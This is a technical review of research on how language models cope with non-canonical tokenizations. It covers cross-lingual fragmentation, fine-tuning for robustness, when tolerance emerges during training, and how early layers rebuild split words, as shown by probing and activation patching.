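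### Fragmentation as a predictor

Fragmentation (tokens per word) can differ severalfold between languages. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) compared translations of the same texts using a Qwen3 tokenizer and found that Hindi needs over four times as many tokens as English, and Odia about ten times as many. A language's script predicted its fragmentation better than the amount of data available in the language did.

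Ghosh and Jyothi report that languages with higher fragmentation are more sensitive to non-canonical tokenization. To examine the link, they fitted a logistic regression to individual ARC questions:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*C* + β₂*F*.

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer under non-canonical tokenization. *C* is 1 if the model answered the question correctly under canonical tokenization and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the question's canonical fragmentation.

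For English, β₁ was 3.42 (p < 0.001) and β₂ was −1.11 (p = 0.021). The odds of a correct non-canonical answer are therefore about 30 times as high when the canonical answer is correct. Each additional token per word multiplies the odds by 0.33, which would lower a 90% chance of success to about 75%. English questions seldom differ by that much, since most English words are a single token. A more typical difference of 0.2 tokens per word would lower the chance from 90% to 88%.

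Ghosh and Jyothi report a similar coefficient for fragmentation in Chinese (−0.97) but a much smaller one in Italian (−0.15) and Basque (−0.14). The Chinese figure is hard to interpret because Chinese does not put spaces between words, so the number of tokens per word depends on how one divides the text into words.

This regression compares questions within one language, so it can't show why accuracy falls more in one language than in another. In Basque, for example, accuracy falls a lot, but fragmentation hardly predicts which questions fail. Even within a language, a question with many tokens per word may contain rare names or technical terms that make it harder for other reasons. Controlling for the canonical answer removes only part of that difference in difficulty.

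A larger problem with comparing languages is that when a language is rare in the training data, its words tend to be split into more tokens and the model also has less text to learn from. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. Accuracy fell as words were split into more tokens in all 50 combinations of model and subject, though only 12 of the trends were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They caution that their data cannot separate the effect of this splitting from that of scarce training data.

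Such correlations can shrink or disappear when researchers account for the amount of data. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured how strongly a model's hidden states express its role as an assistant in different languages. This strength correlated with fragmentation at −0.76, but fragmentation no longer predicted it after controlling for each language's share of web text. A second measure, similarity to the English representation, remained linked to fragmentation. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) attribute the performance gap between languages such as Turkish and English mainly to the amount of training data, but find some evidence that tokenization also plays a role.

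Controlled training gives better evidence that the tokenizer itself matters. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 small models with 54 tokenizers and kept the other conditions fixed in their main comparison. Changing the tokenizer affected every language and tended to affect those with less training data more. Within a language, higher fragmentation was correlated with worse predictions, but the correlation weakened when Meister and colleagues controlled for how much text each model was trained on.

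However, giving a rare language more of the tokenizer's training text did not help. In one test, Tamil received the largest share, and the model got worse at predicting Tamil. All these models read canonical tokens, so the results do not show whether fragmentation itself reduces tolerance of other splits. A direct test would compare how models that differ only in their tokenizer handle retokenized text.

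### Short answers and multiple choice

Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy held up better on free-form questions than on multiple choice. Ghosh and Jyothi report the opposite, but lucky guesses explain much of the disagreement. As with the English results, the last column of the table corrects for guessing by showing roughly what share of its margin above chance (25%) each model lost.

| Model and split | Drop, short answer | Drop, multiple choice | Loss of margin above chance, multiple choice |
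|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random | 26% | 23% | 36% |
| Qwen, random | 16% | 9% | 14% |
| Gemma, random | 11% | 9% | 14% |
| Llama, characters | 45% | 39% | 61% |
| Qwen, characters | 18% | 15% | 24% |
| Gemma, characters | 17% | 23% | 34% |

After this correction, losses are larger on multiple choice in every row except Qwen with random splits. Even without the correction, Gemma lost more on multiple choice under character-level splits.

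The choice of tasks may explain the rest. Ghosh and Jyothi tested models on only two short-answer tasks. In MLQA, the model extracts a phrase from a retokenized passage, so it writes little canonical text of its own to build on. On MGSM, Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters all scored about 45% with canonical tokens. Larger models are usually better at math, so something other than math ability, perhaps the answer format, may have held the scores down.

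### The most accurate model is not always the most robust

In the English tests, the models with higher accuracy on canonical tokenization also kept more of that accuracy with unusual tokenization. Across the 27 languages, Gemma had the highest canonical accuracy but lost more of it than Qwen when text was split into characters.

One possible reason is that splitting words into characters changes Gemma's input more than Qwen's in some scripts. Regmi and colleagues found that Gemma-2 uses 3.13 tokens per Nepali word, less than half of Qwen2.5's 6.57, so Qwen2.5's usual tokens are already closer to single characters. This can't explain a difference in English, where both tokenizers use about 1.3 tokens per word.

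The type of task also matters. Gemma lost less than Qwen on MGSM (17.6% against 21.9%) and only slightly more on MLQA, so most of its disadvantage came from multiple-choice tasks. Those prompts ask for a single letter, and Gemma may have followed this instruction less reliably when it was split into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi did not test this, but in another of their results, Qwen3-4B often ignored the required format, which made random splits appear to raise its accuracy on two multiple-choice tasks by more than a quarter.

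Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more robust. Between 4 and 14 billion parameters, the drop in scores under random splits shrank from 14.6% to 10.8% on MLQA and from 21.1% to 16.2% on MGSM. Models from different families also differ in tokenizer and training data, so a ranking of three of them is weak evidence about accuracy and robustness in general.

### Fine-tuning on English questions

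Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to make Qwen3-8B more robust with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. LoRA leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to some of its weight matrices. For an original matrix *W*₀ and input **x**, the output becomes

**h** = *W*₀**x** + (α/*r*)*BA***x**,

where *A* and *B* are the trained matrices, *r* is their small inner dimension and α is a fixed scaling factor. Ghosh and Jyothi set *r* to 16 and adapted three matrices in the attention part of each layer. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

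The training data were 1,116 English ARC questions. Some runs used 10, 20 or 30 copies of each question, either all canonical or with varied tokenizations. The most successful mix used groups of ten copies: one canonical, one character-level and eight with increasingly long tokenizations, up to three times the canonical length. The table shows average accuracy across languages on the test questions.

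| Training | Canonical | Random | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% |
| 1 canonical copy | 79.2% | 72.3% | 66.3% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% |

Training only on English also raised accuracy in the other languages, but most of the gain came without any unusual tokenization. Training on thirty identical copies with canonical tokenization, which amounts to training for longer, raised accuracy under random splits by 1.9 points. Varying the tokenization across copies added only another 1.1 points.

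The method left the model almost as sensitive to the split as before, although Ghosh and Jyothi call it an effective mitigation. With the best mix, the relative drop went from 8.5% to 8.6% under random splits and from 16.0% to 15.5% under character-level splits. The model improved on ARC questions under every tokenization, perhaps partly by learning their format. ARC was the only one of the six benchmarks with a training set, so the experiment does not show whether these gains extend to other tasks.

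## When in training the tolerance appears

Two studies of models at successive stages of training seem to conflict. Zheng and colleagues found that base models write garbled text after a character-level prompt, and that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage of instruction tuning, fixes most of this. Jain and colleagues found that tolerance of unusual splits already grows during pretraining. They can both be right if a model learns to understand unusually split text before it learns to respond to it fluently.

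### Garbled answers from base models

Zheng and colleagues compared models from two families, OLMo-2 and Tulu 3, at four stages: the base model, and the versions after SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO) and the final reinforcement learning. Tulu 3's base model is Llama 3.1. The prompts were open-ended requests from AlpacaEval, with every character as its own token. The base models received each request as a question followed by "Answer:".

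Three measures described the quality of the answers:

- Spelling is the share of words in the answer that are among the 10,000 most common English words. One-letter words don't count, because base models sometimes repeat a single letter and every letter is on the list.
- Grammaticality is 1 minus the number of grammar mistakes per word. A grammar checker finds nothing wrong with a string of repeated letters, so any answer with a spelling score below 0.5 gets a grammaticality of 0.
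- Win rate is the usual AlpacaEval score, in which 50% means that the answers are as good as those to the canonical prompt. Unlike the other two measures, it takes relevance into account.

Neither base model scored above 0.317 for spelling or 0.260 for grammaticality. The later versions did better on all three measures, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone produced much of the improvement. In the benchmark tests, the final version of OLMo-2-7B reached a win rate of 38.7% with character-level prompts.

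The base models did not fail every time. Grammaticality scores cannot exceed 1, and badly spelled answers score 0, so an average of 0.260 means at least 26% of that model's answers passed the spelling threshold. Some garbled answers were still on topic. When a recipe request mentioned hosting guests, a base model wrote "that you enjoy haviin gauests at your hoome".

### Which parts of fine-tuning matter

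To find out which part of SFT produces the tolerance, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on instructions and responses from the Tulu 3 training data. With character-level prompts, the model scored 0.786 for spelling. They then repeated the training, changing one thing each time.

- SFT normally trains the model to predict only the response, using a loss mask to leave out the instruction. Without the mask, the model learned to predict the whole text, as in pretraining. It still wrote coherent answers.
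- A chat template normally marks the user's turn and the assistant's turn with special markers. Plain "Question:" and "Answer:" labels worked as well.
- With no template at all, the response followed the instruction directly. The spelling score fell to 0.0698.
- In the last variant, the template stayed but the instructions went. Each training example was a response cut in two, with the first part in the user's turn and the rest in the assistant's. At test time, the user's turn held the beginning of a response, such as "Sure, here's a recipe for Kubdari", which is enough to suggest the request. The model scored 0.181 for spelling and 0.158 for grammaticality.

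The model therefore seems to need both a marked boundary and training in which the text after the boundary replies to the text before it. A boundary in the prompt is not enough, since the base models in the earlier test also had "Question:" and "Answer:" labels but no training on them.

The experiment used one small model and one dataset. The drops from 0.786 are too large to be noise, but larger models might need less help. The variant without a template is also hard to interpret. Nothing marks where the instruction ends, so the model may have continued the instruction instead of answering it.

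### The imagined-misspelling explanation

Zheng and colleagues suggest that base and instruction-tuned models both recognize the words in an unusual split but take them for misspellings. A base model continues a text in the same style, and badly misspelled text is usually followed by more misspellings. An instruction-tuned model has learned to write a clean response however the request is written. This would explain why the boundary matters so much, since the style can change there.

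They tested the idea on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 common English words.

| Task | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a word given as single characters | 90.8% | 92.0% |
| Say which of two words is misspelled | 48.2% | 55.8% |

In the repetition task, the prompt included an instruction to correct any typos. The misspelling task had two options, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. One option was a real misspelling in canonical tokens, such as "farme", and the other was a correctly spelled word in single characters, such as f+a+r+m+e+r.

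The repetition scores are good evidence that the base model can recover the word, since it did almost as well as the instruction-tuned model. They are weaker evidence that it understands the word, because a model can repeat a word by joining its letters without knowing what it means.

The misspelling task gives weaker support. A score near 50% fits a model that treats both words as misspelled, but also one that can't do the task. Zheng and colleagues report no scores for pairs in which both words had canonical tokens, which would have shown which explanation was right. If the model treated six separate letters as a heavily misspelled word, we might also expect it to choose that word over one with a single error, and so to score well below 50%. The instruction-tuned model was probably not guessing entirely, since its score of 55.8% on 500 questions is more than two standard errors (about 2.2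 points each) above chance.

Base models might also imitate the unusual split instead of an imagined misspelling. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda from August 2026, describes preliminary experiments in which models wrote more non-canonical tokens as the share of non-canonical words in the prompt rose. When half the words were split unusually, they did so at 8 to 17 times the control rate, although other random changes to the prompt can have a similar effect. Base models hardly ever wrote in small fragments during training, so doing so could be enough to cause spelling mistakes. Giving them prompts with real typos in canonical tokens would help separate the two explanations, because there would be no unusual split to imitate.

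### Hidden states converge during pretraining

Jain and colleagues examined the model's internal states as well as its output. They gave programming problems from HumanEval to checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which are copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining. To retokenize a prompt, they selected each canonical token with 50% probability for a random split. They recorded the hidden state at the prompt's last token, the only position with access to the whole prompt.

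For a tokenization **t** and the canonical tokenization **t**_c, the displacement at a given layer is

**x**(**t**) = **h**(**t**) − **h**(**t**_c),

where **h** is the hidden state at that layer. Jain and colleagues summarize many retokenizations of a prompt with two numbers. The length of the average displacement measures a shift that the retokenizations have in common. The variance measures how much they differ from one another. If every retokenization moved the hidden state to the same new place, the average displacement would be large and the variance zero.

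Both numbers fell considerably during pretraining, though not to zero. The main exception was the last layer, where the average displacement grew. A model therefore represents different splits of a prompt more similarly late in pretraining than early on, but not identically.

The measure is an absolute distance, so it also changes when hidden states in general become longer or shorter. According to Jain and colleagues, the last layer differs from the one before it only by a normalization step, which rescales the vector. If so, the opposite trends in these two layers come from rescaling. Dividing each displacement by the length of the canonical hidden state would make the checkpoints easier to compare.

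Typos produced a similar pattern. Jain and colleagues doubled letters or replaced them with those on neighbouring keys, then tokenized the result canonically. The average displacement again shrank in every layer they examined except the last. Pretraining therefore seems to make hidden states less sensitive to several kinds of disturbance, including typos and unusual splits.

### Predicting a text from its retokenized copy

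In another experiment, Jain and colleagues tested whether a model can use the information in a retokenized text. They made 20 retokenizations of each of 50 Wikipedia passages, this time selecting every token for splitting. They told the model that two texts were identical, then gave it a retokenized copy followed by the canonical version. They measured the average per-token surprisal of the canonical version.

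Without a copy in the prompt, the surprisal was about 2.5 nats per token. With the retokenized copy, it was about 0.06, close to the result with a canonical copy. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore rose from about 8% to 94%. The model must have matched most of the fragments to the canonical tokens they spell. It also kept predicting canonical tokens, even though the copy it had just read was split differently.

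These figures are for the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B, so they do not show how much of the ability comes from pretraining. In the pretraining checkpoints, surprisal with the copy remained high, but it kept falling after surprisal without the copy had levelled off. The checkpoints were therefore getting better at using the retokenized text, not just at predicting Wikipedia.

Like the repetition task, this experiment mainly measures whether a model can match spellings. A model could do well by copying, without understanding the passage.

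### Solving problems from retokenized prompts

To test whether tolerance extends to harder tasks, Jain and colleagues defined pass@retok(*k*), the probability that at least one of *k* different tokenizations of a problem leads to a correct solution. The output is again deterministic, so only the tokenization varies. They modelled the measure on pass@*k*, which keeps the prompt's canonical tokenization and samples *k* answers from the model.

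Suppose that *n* tokenizations have been tried and *c* of them led to a correct solution. Then

pass@retok(*k*) = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the probability that all *k* choices are failures. If 3 of 10 tokenizations succeed, pass@retok(1) is 30% and pass@retok(2) is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. Jain and colleagues calculated this for each problem and averaged the results.

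On HumanEval, OLMo-2-7B's pass@*k* and pass@retok(*k*) rose together throughout training, gradually in pretraining and then sharply at SFT. DPO brought a further gain, and the final reinforcement learning added little. The average failure rate had two main drops, one before step 100,000 of pretraining and a larger one at SFT. At every stage, the model failed more often with retokenized prompts than with canonical ones.

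Jain and colleagues conclude, as Zheng and colleagues do, that post-training plays a dominant role in tolerance. However, SFT also made the model much better at solving problems from canonical prompts. A model that programs better will solve more retokenized problems even if retokenization reduces its accuracy by the same share as before. Isolating tolerance would require comparing the share of accuracy the model keeps at each stage. Jain and colleagues describe robustness as something that follows general ability, not as a separate skill.

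The gap between the two measures also varies by model family. It was very small for Qwen3-8B and much larger for the Gemma and Pythia models.

### Solutions that ordinary sampling misses

Ordinary sampling from the canonical prompt gave better results on average than retokenization on HumanEval and on two versions of the math problems in GSM8K. It also takes less compute, because retokenized prompts are longer. The exceptions are the few HumanEval problems that the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B solved only with a retokenized prompt.

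Such successes can be rare. Jain and colleagues examined five problems for which they had tried 256 retokenizations each. Thirteen retokenizations succeeded on one problem, four on another and one on each of the other three. Starting from these 20 successes, they rejoined tokens one BPE merge at a time and kept a merge only if the new program still passed the tests. This produced 459 more successful tokenizations for three of the problems and none for the other two, and it never reached the canonical tokenization. For the three problems, success did not depend on one exact split, but it seemed to require some departure from the canonical one.

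Retokenization is most likely to help on open-ended tasks such as programming, where many answers are correct. Moderate splitting worked better than splitting every token. Beyond that, Jain and colleagues could not say which splits help on which problems.

Retokenization appeared to beat ordinary sampling on MMLU, but the result means little because each question has only four options. Someone guessing at random would pick the right answer at least once in ten tries on 94% of the questions.

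Jain and colleagues also checked whether retokenization leads to different kinds of programs. They converted each program into a tree that represents its structure and ignores the names of variables. The distance between two programs is

*d* = 1 − 2|*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂| / (|*S*₁| + |*S*₂|),

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the collections of small subtrees found in each. It is 0 for identical structures and 1 for programs with no subtree in common. Correct programs from retokenized prompts were about as varied as those from ordinary sampling. Programs from the two methods were also about as far from each other as programs from the same method. Retokenization therefore produces real variety, but mostly within the range that ordinary sampling covers.

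On HumanEval, prompts with typos gave better results than retokenized prompts but worse results than ordinary sampling. Jain and colleagues suggest that typos lead to more exploration because they can change the prompt's wording and meaning. But typos were ahead even at *k* = 1, where variety can't help because there is only one attempt. A simpler explanation is that the typos did less damage because they affected only the written description of each problem, not the surrounding code. Jain and colleagues mention no such limit for retokenization.

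### Understanding before fluent answers

The two sets of experiments are consistent if pretraining teaches a model to understand unusual splits and instruction tuning teaches it to respond to them fluently. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* offers a similar interpretation.

Several results support this reading. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B repeated split words almost as well as the instruction-tuned version, and some garbled answers from base models were relevant to the request. OLMo-2's hidden states became less sensitive to retokenization before any instruction tuning, and later checkpoints made better use of a retokenized copy. The single-split tests by Wolf and colleagues also used a base model, and the median split hardly changed the model's predictions.

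In the ablations, neither the loss mask nor the exact template mattered, but the model had to learn that a reply follows the boundary. The training data used canonical tokens, so the model could not practise reading other splits. The simplest explanation is that SFT gave it a new way to respond to text it could already partly read.

The tests also differed in severity. Zheng and colleagues split every prompt into single characters, while Jain and colleagues mostly used milder splits. This helps explain why base models failed so badly in Zheng's experiments, while pass@retok was already rising during pretraining in Jain's.

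The division between the two stages is probably incomplete. The lowest surprisal with a retokenized copy came from an instruction-tuned model, and the pretraining checkpoints did much worse. Instruction tuning may therefore improve understanding as well, or it may only make the model better at following the statement that the two texts are identical. Researchers could help settle this by comparing the probabilities that base and tuned models give to each option in multiple-choice questions, since neither model would have to write an answer.

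Pretraining can teach this skill without non-canonical text because ordinary text contains many rare words, names and word forms that the tokenizer splits into several pieces. The model has to learn to combine these pieces to predict what follows.

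## How early layers rebuild a split word

When a model receives "cats" as ca+ts, the hidden state at "ts" often becomes similar to the hidden state for the whole token "cats". This detokenization happens mostly in the early layers. In Llama-2-7B, attention in layer 1 brings information about the first fragment to the position of the last one, and the MLP combines the two. This process fails for some splits, and the model may then treat the last fragment as the start of a new word.

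### Neurons that respond to whole words

The term "detokenization" dates from 2022, when researchers looked at which pieces of text most strongly activated individual neurons, the units that make up an MLP. In early layers, many neurons responded to the last token of a particular word, such as "ing" in Trend+ing. Some neurons near the output did the reverse and helped spell words out. One in the last layer responded to "st" and raised the probability of "rag", the next token in st+rag+glers. These models had a modified activation function that made their neurons easier to interpret, whereas the same researchers had learned almost nothing about early neurons in ordinary models.

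A model can't give every word and phrase its own neuron. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, but a model with 6.9 billion parameters may have only about 524,000 neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used 21 two-word terms, such as "social security", to show how neurons can represent phrases in combination. Some neurons distinguished a term almost perfectly from pairs that contained only one of its words, but they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token pair observed.

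Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that language models process text in four stages, starting with detokenization. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a side effect of detokenization in words split into several tokens. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into n+ort+he+astern, none of which means "north" or "east". Feucht and colleagues trained probes to use the hidden state at a given position to identify the token there and the ones before it. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a multi-token word, but not at other tokens.

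This suggests that information about the word replaces information about its pieces, though information about the pieces may persist in a form that a simple probe can't read. Feucht and colleagues used the effect to list the words a model knows, but found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the texts they searched.

### Reading the word at its last fragment

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, read whole words from hidden states. They first tested whether Llama-2-7B distinguishes words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping those that typically begin or end words in those positions. A simple classifier distinguished the two groups with 89% accuracy from the hidden state of the last token in layer 13, but with only 61% accuracy from the next-to-last token. The difference therefore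 depends on the word being complete, as one would expect if the model assembles it at the last token.

To find out which word the hidden state represents, they used words that normally have a single token:

1. They took words of more than three letters from Wikipedia text and split each at random into two to five tokens.
2. They gave the model the split word, preceded by the 100 tokens that came before it in the text.
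3. At each layer, they compared the hidden state of the last fragment with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary.
4. They counted a success if the best match was the original word.

The read-out at layer ℓ is the token *v* that maximizes **h**_ℓ · **e**_*v*, where **h**_ℓ is the hidden state and **e**_*v* is the token's input embedding. This is a variant of the logit lens, which normally uses the output vectors to show which next token scores highest at a layer. Using input embeddings instead shows which word the model has just read.

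The success rate began to rise after layer 4, passed 80% at layer 15 and then fell, possibly because later layers shift to predicting the next token. For 93.2% of the words, the read-out succeeded in at least one layer. Counting success in any layer gives each word many chances to match by luck, but such matches are unlikely with 32,000 tokens to choose from. Three other models showed a similar pattern, and the method also recovered many misspelled words. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) likewise found canonical tokens in the hidden states of randomly split text.

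Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues substituted the hidden state of the last fragment for X in a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the correct word in 64% of cases, although it had received only one vector for the whole word. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's hidden state produced the correct word.

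Kaplan and colleagues then looked at how the whole word gets into the hidden state. In layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0), the last token of a two-token word gave more attention to the fragment before it than a whole-word token gave to the word before it, but in most later layers it gave less. They also applied the read-out to MLP outputs, where the whole word often appeared a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state.

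To test whether these MLP outputs matter, researchers split words such as "eating" into eat+ing and removed the outputs that the read-out identified as the whole word. This affected only about 5% of layers, but the success rate fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. The experiment is partly circular because it removes the same signal that the read-out detects.

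A second test avoids this problem by measuring what the model can do with the word. Kaplan and colleagues asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. Accuracy was 88%, but fell to 74% when they removed random MLP outputs and to 41% when they removed the outputs that matched the country's name. They conclude that the model first gathers the fragments and then retrieves the word from an "inner lexicon" stored in the MLP weights.

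### Attention weights that match fragments

To gather a word's fragments, the model's attention has to pick them out from the surrounding text. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found that the first-layer weights of the smallest version of GPT-2 favour fragments that belong together. Their analysis did not require running the model on any text.

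Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which calculate their attention weights separately. GPT-2 starts from the sum of a token embedding and a vector for the token's position. Kamoda and colleagues could therefore separate the score that a first-layer head gives to an earlier token into six terms. One of these depends on which two tokens are involved:

T(*i*, *j*) = **e**_*i* W **e**_*j*ᵀ / (σ_*i* σ_*j*).

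Here **e**_*i* is the embedding of the current token, **e**_*j* is the embedding of the earlier token, and W is a matrix the head learned in training. The two σ's come from a normalization step. A higher T makes the head attend more to the earlier token.

Kamoda and colleagues calculated T for the fragment "iens" paired with each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, "sap" scored highest and "Al" second, which give "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the same head's top matches included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

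They then used AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one, to check whether each head gives high scores to pairs that are common in web text. Head 7 reached 0.88, the highest of the twelve heads. Head 1, which favours earlier copies of the current token, scored 0.40. Two of the other terms depend on position and together favour nearby tokens, so a head such as head 7 tends to attend to a nearby fragment that is likely to pair with the current token.

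Weights alone don't show how later layers use this information. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that their analysis doesn't explain how the model turns the mechanism off for whole-word tokens, which have no fragments to gather.

### Measuring how well a word is rebuilt

In June 2026, a further set of experiments traced cause and effect, mainly in Llama-2-7B. They used words with a single canonical token and measured success by canonicity, which is how closely the late-layer representation of a split word matches that of the same word given as one token:

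canonicity(**t**) = **h**(**t**) · **h**(**t**_c) / (|**h**(**t**)| |**h**(**t**_c)|).

Canonicity is the cosine of the angle between the last-token hidden states of the split word **t** and the whole word **t**_c. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction. The formula ignores the length of the vectors, so canonicity avoids the rescaling problem that affects the distances Jain and colleagues measured.

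The experiments measured canonicity at layer 30 of 32, where it was most closely related to the model's predictions. The table compares the 20% of split words with the highest canonicity to the 20% with the lowest. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is 0 when they are identical.

| | Top fifth | Bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Average canonicity | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Same most likely next token as the whole word | 78% | 24% |
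| KL divergence from the whole word's predictions | 0.09 | 1.86 |

### When the last fragment looks like a new word

The model can rebuild a word from one split but fail to rebuild the same word from another. It handles ad+vanced well, but after advance+d it predicts continuations that treat the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Three more examples show the model's top prediction for the next token.

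| Whole word | Successful split | Failed split |
|---|---|---|
| shown: "in" (21.1%) | sh+own: "in" (19.6%) | show+n: "ights" (4.1%) |
| cried: "out" (13.4%) | c+ried: "out" (14.8%) | cr+ied: "ie" (41.8%) |
| median: "household" (10.6%) | med+ian: "et" (8.5%) | media+n: "ation" (15.9%) |

After show+n, the model predicts "nights", and after media+n, it predicts "nation". These are misreadings, because Llama-2's tokenizer has separate tokens for a letter that starts a word and a letter that continues one, and the "n" in these splits is the token that continues a word.

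Splits that make sense to a reader can be worse than arbitrary ones. The model does worse with advance+d and show+n, which separate a verb from its ending, than with ad+vanced and sh+own, which cut through the verb. One possible reason is that "advance", "show" and "media" are complete words, so nothing suggests that more letters will follow. This can't be the full explanation, because "cr" is not a word and cr+ied also fails. The examples in the table are extreme cases, chosen from the words with the largest gap between their best and worst splits, and the model saw them without surrounding text.

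### Activation patching

Activation patching is a way to find out which part of a network causes a difference between two outputs. It copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and measures how the result changes. In one test, the two inputs were po+or, which the model rebuilds successfully, and err+or, which it doesn't:

1. The model processes po+or, and the program stores the output of one component at the position of "or".
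2. The model processes err+or, but the program replaces that component's output at "or" with the stored one.
3. The remaining layers run as usual. At layer 30, the program measures how similar the hidden state is to the one for the whole word "poor".

If the component carries the information that matters, the second run should move towards "poor". The result is the share of the gap closed:

(*s*_patched − *s*_failed) / (*s*_successful − *s*_failed).

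Each *s* is the similarity to the whole word "poor". It is 0% if the patch changes nothing and 100% if the patched run does as well as po+or.

Po+or and err+or end in the same token, so the model starts with the same embedding at the last position in both runs. Any later difference at that position must come from the first fragment, and only attention can move that information between positions. Comparing such pairs therefore isolates the contribution of attention.

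To isolate the MLP's role, the experiments used pairs of words with the same first token, such as fo+lder and fo+od. Attention can bring nearly the same information from "fo" in both words. The layer 1 attention outputs in such pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.948, compared with 0.739 for words with different first tokens. The MLP has to combine the information from "fo" with the last fragment, which differs between the two words.

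### Two stages in layer 1

In both kinds of pair, patching a single component of layer 1 closed about half of the gap.

| Patched component | Pairs share | Failed | Patched | Successful | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | last fragment | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 53% |
| MLP | first fragment | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 52% |

The two percentages come from different pairs, so they are not shares of one total. In a control test, copying the same component's output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap for attention and 12% for the MLP.

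The patches also made the model's most likely next token match that of the whole word more often. The attention patch raised the match rate from 3.5% to 27.6%, and the MLP patch raised it from 1.9% to 26.8%. The rates for successful splits were 60.4% and 64.0%, so a single patch restored much of the behaviour but not all of it.

Most of the attention signal passed through three heads, and one of them closed 17% of the gap by itself. The signal is a small change to the hidden state whose direction depends on the first fragment. The MLP then combines this signal with the last fragment's embedding to produce something close to the whole word's representation.

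Attention in layer 1 also reads earlier tokens in ordinary text, so the effect might have had little to do with split words. A control experiment therefore used pairs of whole words, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Because "the cat" has no single-token version to compare with, the experiment measured similarity to the hidden state in the run that supplied the patch. By this measure, the attention patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but only 6.2% for whole-word pairs.

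These results match Kaplan and colleagues' finding that attention acts first and the MLP second. But Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as retrieving a stored word, while the patching experiments suggest that it applies a continuous transformation to the incoming signal. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" and say that a word may be built from several stored vectors in more than one layer.

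### Words in more than two pieces

Longer words need only a few more layers. The experiments compared pairs of words, each up to six tokens long, that differed only in the first token, such as ant+ic+ipa+tion and part+ic+ipa+tion. This time, the program copied the entire hidden state at the last position, one layer at a time, to find the layer at which it contained enough information for later layers to finish rebuilding the word.

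In Llama-2-7B, patching closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words split into two pieces, by layer 5 for three pieces and by layer 6 for six pieces. The third piece added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one. Fewer layers were needed when the differing token was close to the last one. For two three-piece words that differed only in the middle token, patching closed 80% of the gap by layer 3.

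Layer 2 is much earlier than layer 15, where Kaplan and colleagues' read-out worked best, but the two methods measure different things. Patching detects information that later layers can use, whatever its form, while the read-out succeeds only once the hidden state resembles the word's input embedding.

In longer words, the middle fragments help pass along information about the first fragment. To show this, the program reversed the patching by copying hidden states from the failed run into the successful one at the middle positions. In the example above, "ic" and "ipa" are the same in both words, so their hidden states can differ only in the information they carry from "ant" or "part". If replacing those states lowers canonicity at "tion", some of the information about the first fragment must have travelled through them.

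Replacing all the middle positions together lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. These drops are larger than they look, because even the wrong word has a canonicity above zero. In the two-piece test, the failed splits had an average similarity of 0.44 to a different word, about half the score of the successful ones.

Each middle position had most of its effect within a span of two or three layers, which started about one layer later for each step along the word. The positions also partly compensated for one another. In five-piece words, replacing all of them together did 1.6 times as much damage as the sum of replacing each one separately. These parallel routes may explain why the model needs so little extra depth for each additional piece.

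### Positional encoding and depth

The same two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, which came from eight families and had between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. The number of layers varied considerably, and the only design feature that correlated with this variation was positional encoding, which is how a model represents the order of its tokens.

- Learned absolute encoding, used in GPT-2, adds a trained vector for each position to the token embedding.
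- Rotary encoding (RoPE), used in Llama, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. The result reflects the distance between two tokens.
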